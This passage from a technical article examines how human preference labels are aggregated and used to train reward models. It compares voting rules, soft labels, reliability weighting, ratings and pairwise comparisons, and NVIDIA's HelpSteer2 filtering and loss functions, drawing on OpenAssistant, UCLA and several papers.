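The majorities form a cycle, although every individual ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this possibility in the eighteenth century. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the smallest majority, which gives the order A, B, C. This order contradicts 10 of the 27 pairwise preferences in the nine rankings, fewer than any other order does.

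Other voting rules give different results. A Borda count awards points by position, here two for first place, one for second and none for third. A and B tie with 10 points each, and C gets 7. Copeland's rule counts how many other answers each answer beats, and all three tie with one win each. The choice of rule therefore partly determines which answers the model is trained to prefer.

Ranked pairs works better than the Borda count when some answers are nearly identical. Suppose five labellers prefer A to B and four prefer B to A. Then a slightly worse copy of B is added, and everyone ranks it directly below B. The Borda count now gives A 10 points and B 13, so adding the copy makes B win instead of A. Ranked pairs still puts A first. Tideman's 1987 paper was about this problem.

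Ranked pairs is much less useful, however, with only three rankings. If three complete rankings of three answers produce a cycle, every majority in it must be two to one. Since no majority is weaker than the others, the result depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. Such cycles are uncommon, and even random rankings would produce one only about 6 percent of the time.

### What the merged order leaves out

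The OpenAssistant dataset stores a single position for each ranked answer, with 0 for the best. It doesn't record whether A beat B by nine votes to none or by five to four. The margin matters because nine people voting by coin toss would split five to four about half the time, but be unanimous less than once in 200 votes.

The reward model's training data also lack this information. OpenAssistant used the same loss function as InstructGPT, so every pair from a merged order counts equally. In the nine-voter example, one of the three pairs trains the reward model to score A above C, although five of the nine labellers preferred C.

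A user on GitHub asked whether future releases could include the individual rankings, since researchers know little about how different merging methods affect training. The reply was that nobody had planned this, but it was possible if a volunteer did the work. Without those rankings, outsiders can't calculate how often the labellers agreed or try another voting rule. The dataset keeps a little more detail for ratings, including the average score and the number of people who rated.

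A complete order can also suggest differences that the votes don't support. In *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem*, Contucci, Panizzi and colleagues (2014) merged 24,921 people's rankings of five jokes. Tideman's method and two others all produced the order E, D, C, B, A. But many other orders fitted the votes almost equally well, and they all agreed only that D and E were better than the other three. The researchers concluded that any finer order would just amplify noise. A complete order based on only three people's rankings deserves even less confidence.

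### Keeping the vote shares

Developers can avoid much of this loss by training on the vote shares themselves, which researchers call soft labels. If a share v of labellers prefers A to B, the reward model's loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -v \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1 - v)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance that A wins equals v. A five-to-four vote therefore moves the two scores toward a difference of only 0.22, and a seven-to-two vote toward 1.25. A unanimous vote pushes the scores apart without limit, as an ordinary label does.

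Soft labels still involve a choice of voting rule. No set of scores can match all three majorities in the nine-voter cycle, and the best fit gives A and B equal scores, 0.45 above C. This matches the Borda result because, when every pair has the same number of votes, fitting the Bradley-Terry model orders the answers by their total pairwise wins, which are also their Borda points.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared reward models trained on vote shares and on majority verdicts. Neither kind was consistently more accurate. For models trained on MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements of each comparison, majority verdicts gave 75.9 percent accuracy on one benchmark, against 71.7 for vote shares. On a second benchmark, vote shares did better, with 59.3 percent against 57.1. Models trained on majority verdicts tended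 to be overconfident. When the researchers used the MultiPref reward models to train a language model, the one based on majority verdicts soon led to worse answers, according to a separate, stronger reward model. This supports using vote shares, although no people judged the final answers.

A vote share near one half can still mean either that two answers are almost the same or that they are very different and people are divided between them. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers nearly equal scores. Fang and colleagues try to separate the cases by giving each answer an average score and a spread. They prove that comparisons alone can't determine these values, but that adding two binary labels per answer can. One label records whether the answer passes a low quality threshold, and the other whether it passes a high one. Their models were more accurate with these extra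 labels, but the labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may reflect the judgement of those models.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that soft labels are especially suitable when the right answer depends on the labellers' own experience. For a factual question, the best-informed labeller's answer may be more useful to a developer than an accurate record of how many labellers got it wrong.

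### Weighting labellers by reliability

A simple majority can waste a good labeller's knowledge. Suppose one labeller is right 95 percent of the time and two others 60 percent. Their majority is right only 82 percent of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the first labeller alone. If the good labeller chooses A and the other two choose B, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \left(\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right)^2 \approx 8.4$$

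or a probability of about 89 percent, assuming independent errors and no prior reason to favour either answer.

Nobody knows each labeller's accuracy in advance, but in 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate it without an answer key. The method starts from a rough consensus, such as the majority verdicts, and estimates how often each labeller disagrees with it. It then recalculates the consensus, giving more weight to the labellers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

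Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this method to MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons by 227 labellers. They estimated how often each labeller says "first", "second" or "tie" when each of these is the true verdict. These estimates can reveal habits, such as calling too many ties, as well as overall accuracy. They dropped the comparisons that came out as ties and gave the others more weight when reliable labellers agreed.

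Weighting votes by labellers' reliability seems to help a little, but not always. The share of ties rose from 12 percent under equal voting to 29 percent under reliability weighting. A small Llama model trained with DPO on the new labels won 46.6 percent of the time on the Arena-Hard test, up from 43.7. Just removing the comparisons that labellers had said they were least confident about raised the figure to 45.2, about half the gain. With a different base model, Arena-Hard results for DPO fell from 78.2 to 77.1.

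It also needs many labels per person. Huang and colleagues found that most of their lowest reliability scores belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons, which made the estimates unstable. In a project like OpenAssistant, the estimates would be more accurate for the most active volunteers than for the thousands of occasional ones. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a plain majority vote beat Dawid and Skene's method when 10 to 20 fairly accurate people labelled the data.

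A deeper problem is that the method measures reliability by agreement with the consensus, so a careful labeller with unusual tastes can look unreliable, and a group with a shared bias can look excellent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes judging labellers by their own consistency instead, for example by whether they give the same answer when asked again later or in different words. People with unusual but stable tastes would then no longer look unreliable, though a stable bias would still go undetected.

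### Predicting other people's votes

Another approach is meant to recover the right answer even when most labellers are wrong. Each labeller states their own choice and predicts how others will choose. The method then favours the answer that is more popular than the labellers predicted.

Suppose six of nine labellers choose an answer that repeats a common misconception, and three choose the correct one. The six assume that almost everyone agrees with them, so they predict 10 percent support for the correct answer. The three know that the misconception is widespread, so they predict 30 percent. The correct answer's actual support is 33 percent, which is higher than the average prediction of 17 percent, so the method picks it even though most labellers chose the other answer.

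*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) tested a version of this idea for rankings, using 12,384 responses from 1,152 online workers. The workers ordered countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, in sets of four or five. The researchers compared the merged orders with the true ones on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. When workers ranked four items and predicted the most common ranking, Copeland's rule alone scored 0.15, and adding the predictions raised this to 0.66. For sets of five, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.85. When workers predicted only the most popular first choice, the score for sets of four rose only from 0.23 to 0.39.

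These are large improvements, but the votes alone were almost useless here, so there was a lot of room to improve. Each question also had a factual answer that some workers might know. The method could help with answers that contain checkable errors. It helps less when labellers choose between two styles of poem, because there may be no hidden expert knowledge to recover. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using their data to train reward models, but did not test this. Asking for predictions also gives labellers a second task for every label.

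### Merging thumbs

OpenAssistant's volunteers could also give any message a thumbs up or thumbs down. Merging these votes is much simpler than merging rankings because the developer only has to count them. Counts can't form a cycle, and the share of positive votes gives some idea of whether an answer is acceptable. The number of thumbs up is less useful because it also depends on how many people saw the message.

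But a vote count combines votes from labellers with different thresholds for approval. Suppose ten labellers all prefer A to B. Six are lenient and approve of both answers, three are strict and reject both, and one approves only of A. A gets seven approvals and B gets six, although all ten labellers would rank A above B. The one-vote difference comes from the only labeller whose threshold lies between the two answers.

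The result can even reverse if different people judge each answer. If only the three strict labellers see A and only the six lenient ones see B, A gets no approval and B gets full approval, although all nine prefer A. OpenAssistant's rankings avoided this because each labeller saw the whole set of answers.

A method like Dawid and Skene's could estimate how strict each person is, but only if enough answers have labels from more than one person. In a chat product, usually only one user sees a given answer, so the developer has no second label to compare with the first.

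## The same answers rated and compared at UCLA

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports that the two formats disagreed on about 60 percent of pairs, with similar figures for human labellers and for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. But most of the disagreements involved a tie in one format. In the human data, a different answer won in each format for only about one pair in seven.

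### One set of answers, two formats

Alpaca-7B, a small open model from Stanford, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled them, producing 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons. The researchers requested each comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged 500 of the pairs in two formats. They rated single answers from 1 to 7 in one format, and in the other they chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The guidelines for both formats asked them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgement. Four people judged each item, which gave 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues call the comparisons "rankings", although each involved only two answers.

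The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, treating equal ratings as ties. For each item, they combined the labels of three of the four people. They counted a pair as consistent only if both formats gave exactly the same result.

### Ties and reversals

The table shows the human results as percentages of the 500 pairs.

| | Comparisons: tie | Comparisons: first answer better | Comparisons: second answer better |
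|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first answer better | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second answer better | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Ratings and comparisons agreed on 40.6 percent of pairs. On 45.0 percent, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. On 14.2 percent, they gave opposite winners. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, about a third had opposite winners, whereas half would if the formats were unrelated.

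These conflicts affect training in different ways. Developers often drop ties, so they lose a comparison when one format produces a tie. A reversal is worse because it trains the reward model to move the two scores in the opposite direction.

The 60 percent figure therefore exaggerates how often the formats contradict each other, but the agreement is still poor. If ratings and comparisons were unrelated, the table's row and column totals would still produce some matches:

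$$0.408 \times 0.309 + 0.291 \times 0.320 + 0.300 \times 0.371 \approx 0.33$$

The observed 40.6 percent is only about eight points above the agreement expected by chance. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, agreement was 42 percent, compared with 38 percent expected by chance under the same calculation. Only 9 percent of its pairs had opposite winners in the two formats, but 49 percent had a tie in just one format.

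The experiment's design probably contributed to the mismatch in ties. The tie button in the comparison task read "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". People giving ratings saw no such warning, and they could not know that two equal ratings would later count as a tie. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among raters, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both become 5 and count as a tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes the same kind of conflict in AI judges, and reduces it by using the probabilities a judge assigns to different scores instead of a single whole number.

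The two formats picked opposite winners more often when the answers were close in quality. The two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.28 points when the formats picked opposite winners, compared with 1.58 points when they picked the same one.

### Different people or different formats

According to an appendix, 13 people did the ratings and 13 others did the comparisons, so ordinary disagreement between people must explain part of the gap. Bansal and colleagues measured this disagreement within the comparison task by checking one labeller's verdict against the majority of three others. The two matched 62.7 percent of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons agree 63.1 percent of the time (40.6 + 45.0/2).

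Changing both the people and the format lowered this measure no more than changing the people alone. But the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the combined verdicts of three people should be more stable than one person's. If format had no effect, the second figure should probably be higher than the first.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, so different labellers can't explain its inconsistency. GPT-4 was also inconsistent, on 50 percent of pairs in a smaller test. The researchers also collected ratings of two answers shown side by side and compared them with the ratings of single answers. The two sets of ratings disagreed on 58 percent of 500 pairs, even though both used the same scale.

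Bansal and colleagues suggest that labellers focus on different qualities when they see two answers together. But two rounds of single-answer ratings might disagree with each other nearly as often as ratings disagree with comparisons. The experiment needed a second group to rate the same answers one at a time, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect without a change of format.

Labellers' written explanations give some support to the idea that raters and people comparing answers have different priorities. For one prompt, which asked for a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling", the people comparing answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. The raters marked the denser answer down for being dense and not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters favouring dense answers and people making comparisons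 favouring accuracy. The explanations also came from separate groups, so they don't establish a consistent bias in either format.

In a later study, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, and chose the better of two. The results from marking single translations and from choosing the better of two agreed least. Different labellers therefore can't be the whole explanation for such disagreement, although the translators may also have been inconsistent from one session to the next.

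Comparing translations also did little to improve agreement among the translators. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance. For Chinese to English, alpha was 0.22 when translators marked single translations and 0.24 when they chose the better one. For English to German, it was 0.23 and 0.24. Marking errors side by side clearly improved agreement only for English to German, where alpha reached 0.36.

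Recent AI judges show the same problem, especially with similar answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores for single answers with their choices between pairs. GPT-5-Chat's scores and choices agreed on 78 percent of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, but on only 42 percent when one model had written all the answers, a setup closer to the UCLA experiment.

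There too, format was only one of the causes. On the harder pairs, GPT-5-Chat gave inconsistent verdicts 44 percent of the time when the researchers changed only the order of the answers. In the same study, people who saw these pairs in opposite orders disagreed 33 percent of the time. That roughly indicates how much disagreement comparisons produce by themselves, although the people and answers were different from those at UCLA.

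### What the ratings suggest about thumbs

The UCLA researchers did not collect thumbs feedback, but their ratings allow an inference about it. About 80 percent of the answers scored above 4. If a labeller marked these good and the rest bad, and the marks on two answers were independent, the chance of different marks would be

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

Binary labels would therefore distinguish the two answers in only about 32 percent of pairs. Both answers would be labeled good in 64 percent of pairs and bad in 4 percent. When people compared the answers directly, they picked a winner in 69 percent of pairs.

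The true share could be lower, because some prompts are easier than others, so answers to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together. If the marks on two answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, binary labels would separate about 22 percent of pairs. A stricter threshold would raise the share to 50 percent if labellers approved of only half the answers and the marks were independent.

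AI judges also give most answers high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10, while some judges gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so most pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it called only 3.9 percent of them ties.

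Some ties are correct, however. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well, but one answer in each pair was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models had to judge only how well the answers followed the instructions. The models gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 percent of pairs, but called only 2 to 7 percent ties when they compared the answers directly.

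The researchers then added the same stylistic features to answers that had lost an earlier judgement. This changed the verdict in about 35 percent of cases judged by comparison but only 9 percent of those judged by scores. Scores may have changed less partly because they are less sensitive to any difference, including real differences in quality. Still, giving both answers a thumbs up can be better than a comparison that rewards a confident tone. All the judges in this experiment were AI models, so it doesn't show whether people who click thumbs are similarly resistant to style.

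### How the test format changes the winner

Bansal and colleagues also examined how the feedback format affects a trained system. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human labellers judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

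When people compared the answers directly, randomly chosen Alpaca answers won 33.9 percent of the time. Answers picked by the reward model trained on ratings won 39.2 percent, a gain of 5.3 points, and answers picked by the one trained on comparisons won 45.1 percent, a gain of 11.2 points. When people rated the answers instead, the model trained on ratings gave the larger gain, 5 points versus 4.3.

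The 5.9-point lead under comparisons is more convincing than the 0.7-point lead under ratings. With 553 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller lead could easily be chance. The researchers repeated the experiment in several ways, using GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. The table shows the lead, in percentage points, of the system trained on the same format as the test.

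| Experiment | Judge | Lead of comparison-trained system in comparisons | Lead of ratings-trained system in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | People | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Smaller reward models | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Alpaca trained further on the picked answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Ratings converted to comparisons before training | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Every difference is in the same direction. In the last row, both reward models used the same loss function, so the difference must come from the labels, not the training method. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judge, had also produced the training labels, so a system could do well by learning its tendencies in each format. The experiments also share much of their data, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

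If this effect is general, a developer can't settle which format is better by testing in only one of them. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard count wins in comparisons, so they may favour models trained on comparisons over models trained on ratings or thumbs. A fairer test would use a measure independent of both formats, such as known correct answers.

### Ratings and choices in translation

An earlier experiment had such a measure, because human reference translations were available. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) took 400 pairs of machine translations from German into English, choosing pairs of similar length but different quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen others chose the better translation in each pair or said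 they had no preference. The labellers saw some items twice, so the researchers could measure each person's consistency.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Choices between two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for each rater's habits | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Average consistency of one person | 0.40 | 0.51 |

People agreed with one another about equally well when rating translations and when choosing between two. Adjusting each person's ratings for their average and spread improved agreement, because it removed differences in strictness. Individuals seemed more consistent when choosing, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The students also found choosing slightly easier.

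Individual people were far from perfectly consistent when they repeated their own judgements, so some of the disagreement at UCLA would have appeared even if the same people had done the same task twice.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites this experiment as showing that ratings are more reliable than choices, with an alpha of 0.51 against 0.39. Kreutzer and colleagues calculated these figures after keeping only the most consistent people, eight of the 16 raters and five of the 14 who made choices. In the unfiltered data, ratings were no more reliable than choices.

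Ratings did train better models than choices. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of label and compared its scores with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. The correlation was -0.22 for ratings and -0.13 for choices, negative because better translations need fewer edits. They then used the reward models to train a translation system. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with choices.

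Human reliability probably does not explain this advantage, because ratings were again ahead, by 28.2 to 27.8, when the researchers replaced the human labels with simulated ones calculated from the references. A more likely reason is that a rating contains more detail than a choice, which matters when there are only 800 translations to learn from. The result may not carry over to large labelling projects.

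### When comparing beats scoring

Comparisons can make up for their lack of detail if people make them more accurately. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this with seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, such as estimating the area of a circle or the age of a person in a photograph. They randomly assigned 100 workers per task to either give numbers or choose which of two items had the larger value. They converted the numbers into comparisons to see which group made more errors.

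*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the work, gives somewhat different figures. In it, direct comparisons had lower error rates on six of the seven tasks. The difference was large for circles (6 percent against 17) and musical notes (20 against 29), but small for spelling mistakes (40 against 42). Comparisons were also faster on every task. For example, workers took a median of 31 seconds to compare ages and 70 seconds to estimate them.

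Seeing two items together seems to make the judgement itself more precise. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare items by silently scoring each and subtracting, because direct comparisons should then be no more accurate than converted scores.

Their theory asks how much more precise it must be. Each item has a true quality, and a score is that quality plus random error with standard deviation σ_s. In a comparison, the worker picks the item that seems better after a random error with standard deviation σ_c affects the difference between the two. For d items and n labels, the average squared error of the best estimates, in the worst case, is

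$$\text{scores: } \sigma_s^2\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: } C\,\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

where C depends on how widely the items' qualities vary relative to σ_c. Both errors shrink at the same rate as labels accumulate. Once there are enough labels for the formulas to apply, the better format therefore depends on the size of the random errors, not on the number of items or labels.

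The theory does not give the exact point at which the better choice switches between ratings and comparisons. When the true qualities lie between −1 and 1 and σ_c is 1, the 2014 bounds only place C between about 0.00002 and 10,000.

The threshold is easier to see in a simpler case, where labellers estimate the gap between two answers of nearly equal quality and can read N answers in total. If errors are normally distributed, the variance of the estimate is 4σ_s²/N from scores and πσ_c²/N from comparisons, so comparisons are more precise when σ_c is less than about 1.13 times σ_s. If people compared the answers by scoring each one in their heads, σ_c would be 1.41 times σ_s, and it would be better to ask for the scores.

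Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few labels in both formats before choosing one, using items whose true values are known. This is difficult for open-ended answers, which have no true values to check against. Two of the seven tasks, judging advertising slogans and judging the relevance of image search results, also lacked true values, so the researchers counted disagreement between workers as error. On search results, the error rate was 31 percent for comparisons and 35 percent for ratings. On slogans, it was 44 percent for comparisons and 42 percent for ratings. These two tasks are the most similar to judging a chatbot's answers, and they offer little evidence that comparing is more reliable.

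## Scores and comparisons together in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2-Preference, which the chip maker NVIDIA released in October 2024, is a dataset of comparisons between answers for which NVIDIA had already published ratings. In the UCLA study, separate groups rated and compared answers, but here each labeller did both. NVIDIA could therefore train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons of the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two models did about equally well, and that training on ratings first and comparisons second worked better than training on either alone.

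### Ratings, verdicts and reasons

The data cover about 10,000 prompts with two answers each, and Scale AI had three to five labellers judge most pairs. Each labeller first rated both answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then decided which answer was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in about four sentences. Labellers could not choose a tie, because NVIDIA wanted them to look closely at small differences. They could declare both answers invalid, but only for serious failures.

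The guidelines defined each grade by the kind of difference between two answers. "Much better" applied when one answer was correct and the other wasn't, so egg answer A would be much better than D, which gives a hard yolk. "Slightly better" applied to minor differences in clarity or format and to matters of taste. If two answers seemed equal in every other way, labellers had to choose the shorter one, so some unanimous "slightly better" verdicts may reflect this rule rather than anyone's preference.

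The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This is much closer agreement than UCLA found between formats, but the labellers had just given the ratings when they compared the answers, and NVIDIA had removed outliers from both kinds of label. The comparisons still added detail, because when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the merged comparison showed a preference in 45.5 percent of cases.

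### How NVIDIA discarded outlying verdicts

NVIDIA coded each verdict from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better), with no 0. For each pair of answers, it kept the three verdicts closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if the verdicts were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so NVIDIA would drop the pair. This rule removed 10 percent of the pairs.

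NVIDIA then averaged the three verdicts for each pair and dropped any pair whose average rounded to 0. This removed 22 percent of the remaining pairs and left 7,118, of which 6,766 were for training.

Together, the two rules remove every pair on which the three remaining labellers disagree about the winner, whereas a majority vote would have kept these pairs. Two verdicts for different winners are within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Any mix of three such verdicts averages one third or minus one third, which rounds to 0.

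Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw verdicts, 0.843 after the first rule and 0.878 after the second. The higher figures mostly reflect the filtering, so the raw figure is the better guide to how consistent the labellers were. Even if labellers picked among the six verdicts at random, and NVIDIA kept only the sets of three verdicts with the same winner, kappa would be 0.77 or 0.86, depending on whether the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point or two.

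### Strength of preference in the loss

The usual Bradley-Terry loss depends only on which answer won. If Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and m is the strength of the preference, there are two simple ways to include strength:

$$\text{plain: } -\log \sigma(\Delta) \qquad \text{margin: } -\log \sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{scaled: } -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss, which Meta used for its Llama 2 models in 2023, requires a wider gap between the scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which NVIDIA introduced, has the same effect as including a "much better" comparison in the training data three times, without requiring any particular gap.

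The size of the gradient shows how hard training pushes the two scores apart. It is σ(−Δ) for the plain loss, σ(m − Δ) for the margin loss and mσ(−Δ) for the scaled loss. Suppose a labeller finds one answer much better, so m is 3, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher, so Δ is 1. The plain gradient is σ(−1), or 0.27. The margin gradient is σ(2), or 0.88, and the scaled gradient is 3 × 0.27, or 0.81.

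| Score difference | Strength | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The margin and scaled losses are nearly the same in the worked example but differ a lot elsewhere. When the reward model already scores the preferred response 3 points higher, the margin loss still has a fairly large gradient, while the scaled loss has almost none. When the model is badly wrong about a strong preference, the scaled loss has a gradient nearly three times as large as the margin loss.

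Wang and colleagues object that the margin loss is high even for some correct predictions, which could lead the model away from them. In the worked example, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. But the gradient in that case raises the better answer's score further, so the prediction stays correct. A more convincing objection is that the margin loss puts much of its weight on pairs that the model already orders correctly.

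In Meta's own tests, margins helped only slightly. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons, which labellers graded as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. It tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for these grades, and then large ones of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The helpfulness reward model's accuracy rose from 62.5 percent without margins to 63.0 with the small ones and 62.9 with the large ones. The large margins helped most on "significantly better" pairs, raising accuracy from 79.1 to 80.7 percent, but they slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. They also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change.

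### Training on ratings and on comparisons

NVIDIA trained all its reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model's overall score is its average accuracy across four categories. To train on ratings, NVIDIA used regression, which minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the labellers' rating.

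| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with plain loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
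| The 93.7 model after extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 points, which is too little to favour either, since each score has a standard error of about half a point. NVIDIA also chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, which inflates all the results somewhat. The amount of training data differed too, with two passes over about 20,000 rated answers for regression and one pass over 6,766 comparisons for Bradley-Terry training.

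The evidence for collecting both kinds of label comes from models trained on both. When NVIDIA replaced the real comparisons with ones derived from the ratings, the combined model scored 92.9, no better than a model trained on ratings alone. The difference was clearer when NVIDIA trained language models directly with DPO, where real comparisons gave a length-controlled win rate of 40.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and derived ones gave 32.6 percent. The order of training also seemed to matter, since a model trained on comparisons first and ratings second scored only 92.2.

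The last 0.4 points came from extrapolation, in which NVIDIA extended the change in the model's weights between the ratings stage and the comparison stage further in the same direction. A gain this small is hard to distinguish from noise. Removing 42 training prompts that shared a phrase with RewardBench lowered the score before extrapolation by the same amount, from 93.7 to 93.3.

Discarding outliers probably helped. Keeping the pairs with widely spread verdicts lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7. Also using all the verdicts on each pair, instead of only the closest three, lowered it further to 92.3.

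The written reasons were less useful. A model that NVIDIA trained to read both answers, write a reason and then give a verdict scored 88.1, while a version that gave only the verdict scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 examples, with free-form reasons.

### Graded verdicts and ties

Liu and colleagues interpret a grade as a probability. In their method, "slightly better" could mean a 60 percent chance that a person prefers the answer, and a tie means 50 percent. They use this probability in the vote-share loss described for OpenAssistant. Training then moves the difference between the two scores towards 0.41 for "slightly better" and 0 for a tie. If the current difference is 1, a "slightly better" label reduces it, with a gradient of 0.13, whereas the plain, margin and scaled losses would all increase it.

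This reading of grades is questionable. All labellers may call an answer "slightly better" because it avoids a spelling mistake, and the share of people who prefer it is then 100 percent. The method suits labellers who say "slightly" because they are unsure, but it misrepresents those who are sure that the difference is small.

To test how much the extra grades help, Liu and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. It gave the probability that each answer would win, and they converted this into verdicts with two, three or five levels. They then trained small reward models on the verdicts. The table shows the small models' accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

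| Verdicts | Llama model, 1 billion parameters | Gemma model, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five grades | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the improvement came from allowing ties. All the models were about equally accurate on new pairs from the same dataset as the training data.

Their finding that some ties help comes from a second experiment, in which they fixed the number of comparisons at 32,768 and made 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of them ties. Training on ties alone failed because a reward model can fit ties by giving every answer the same score.

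These results suggest that NVIDIA might have gained from keeping the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounded to 0. But the simulated labeller was right on average by design, while NVIDIA's zeros came from people who disagreed. It would take an experiment with human verdicts to find out whether such pairs work as ties or just add noise.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

In March 2025, NVIDIA released a larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). About 46 percent of the prompts are general. The rest cover science and mathematics, programming, and 13 languages other than English, for which labellers needed, respectively, a relevant degree, software engineering experience, and fluency in the language.

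Three to five labellers again judged each pair, with the same six graded verdicts and the same rules for outliers. Weighted kappa was 0.890, but this was again calculated on filtered data. NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for its reward models and still excluded pairs with an average verdict of 0 from their training.

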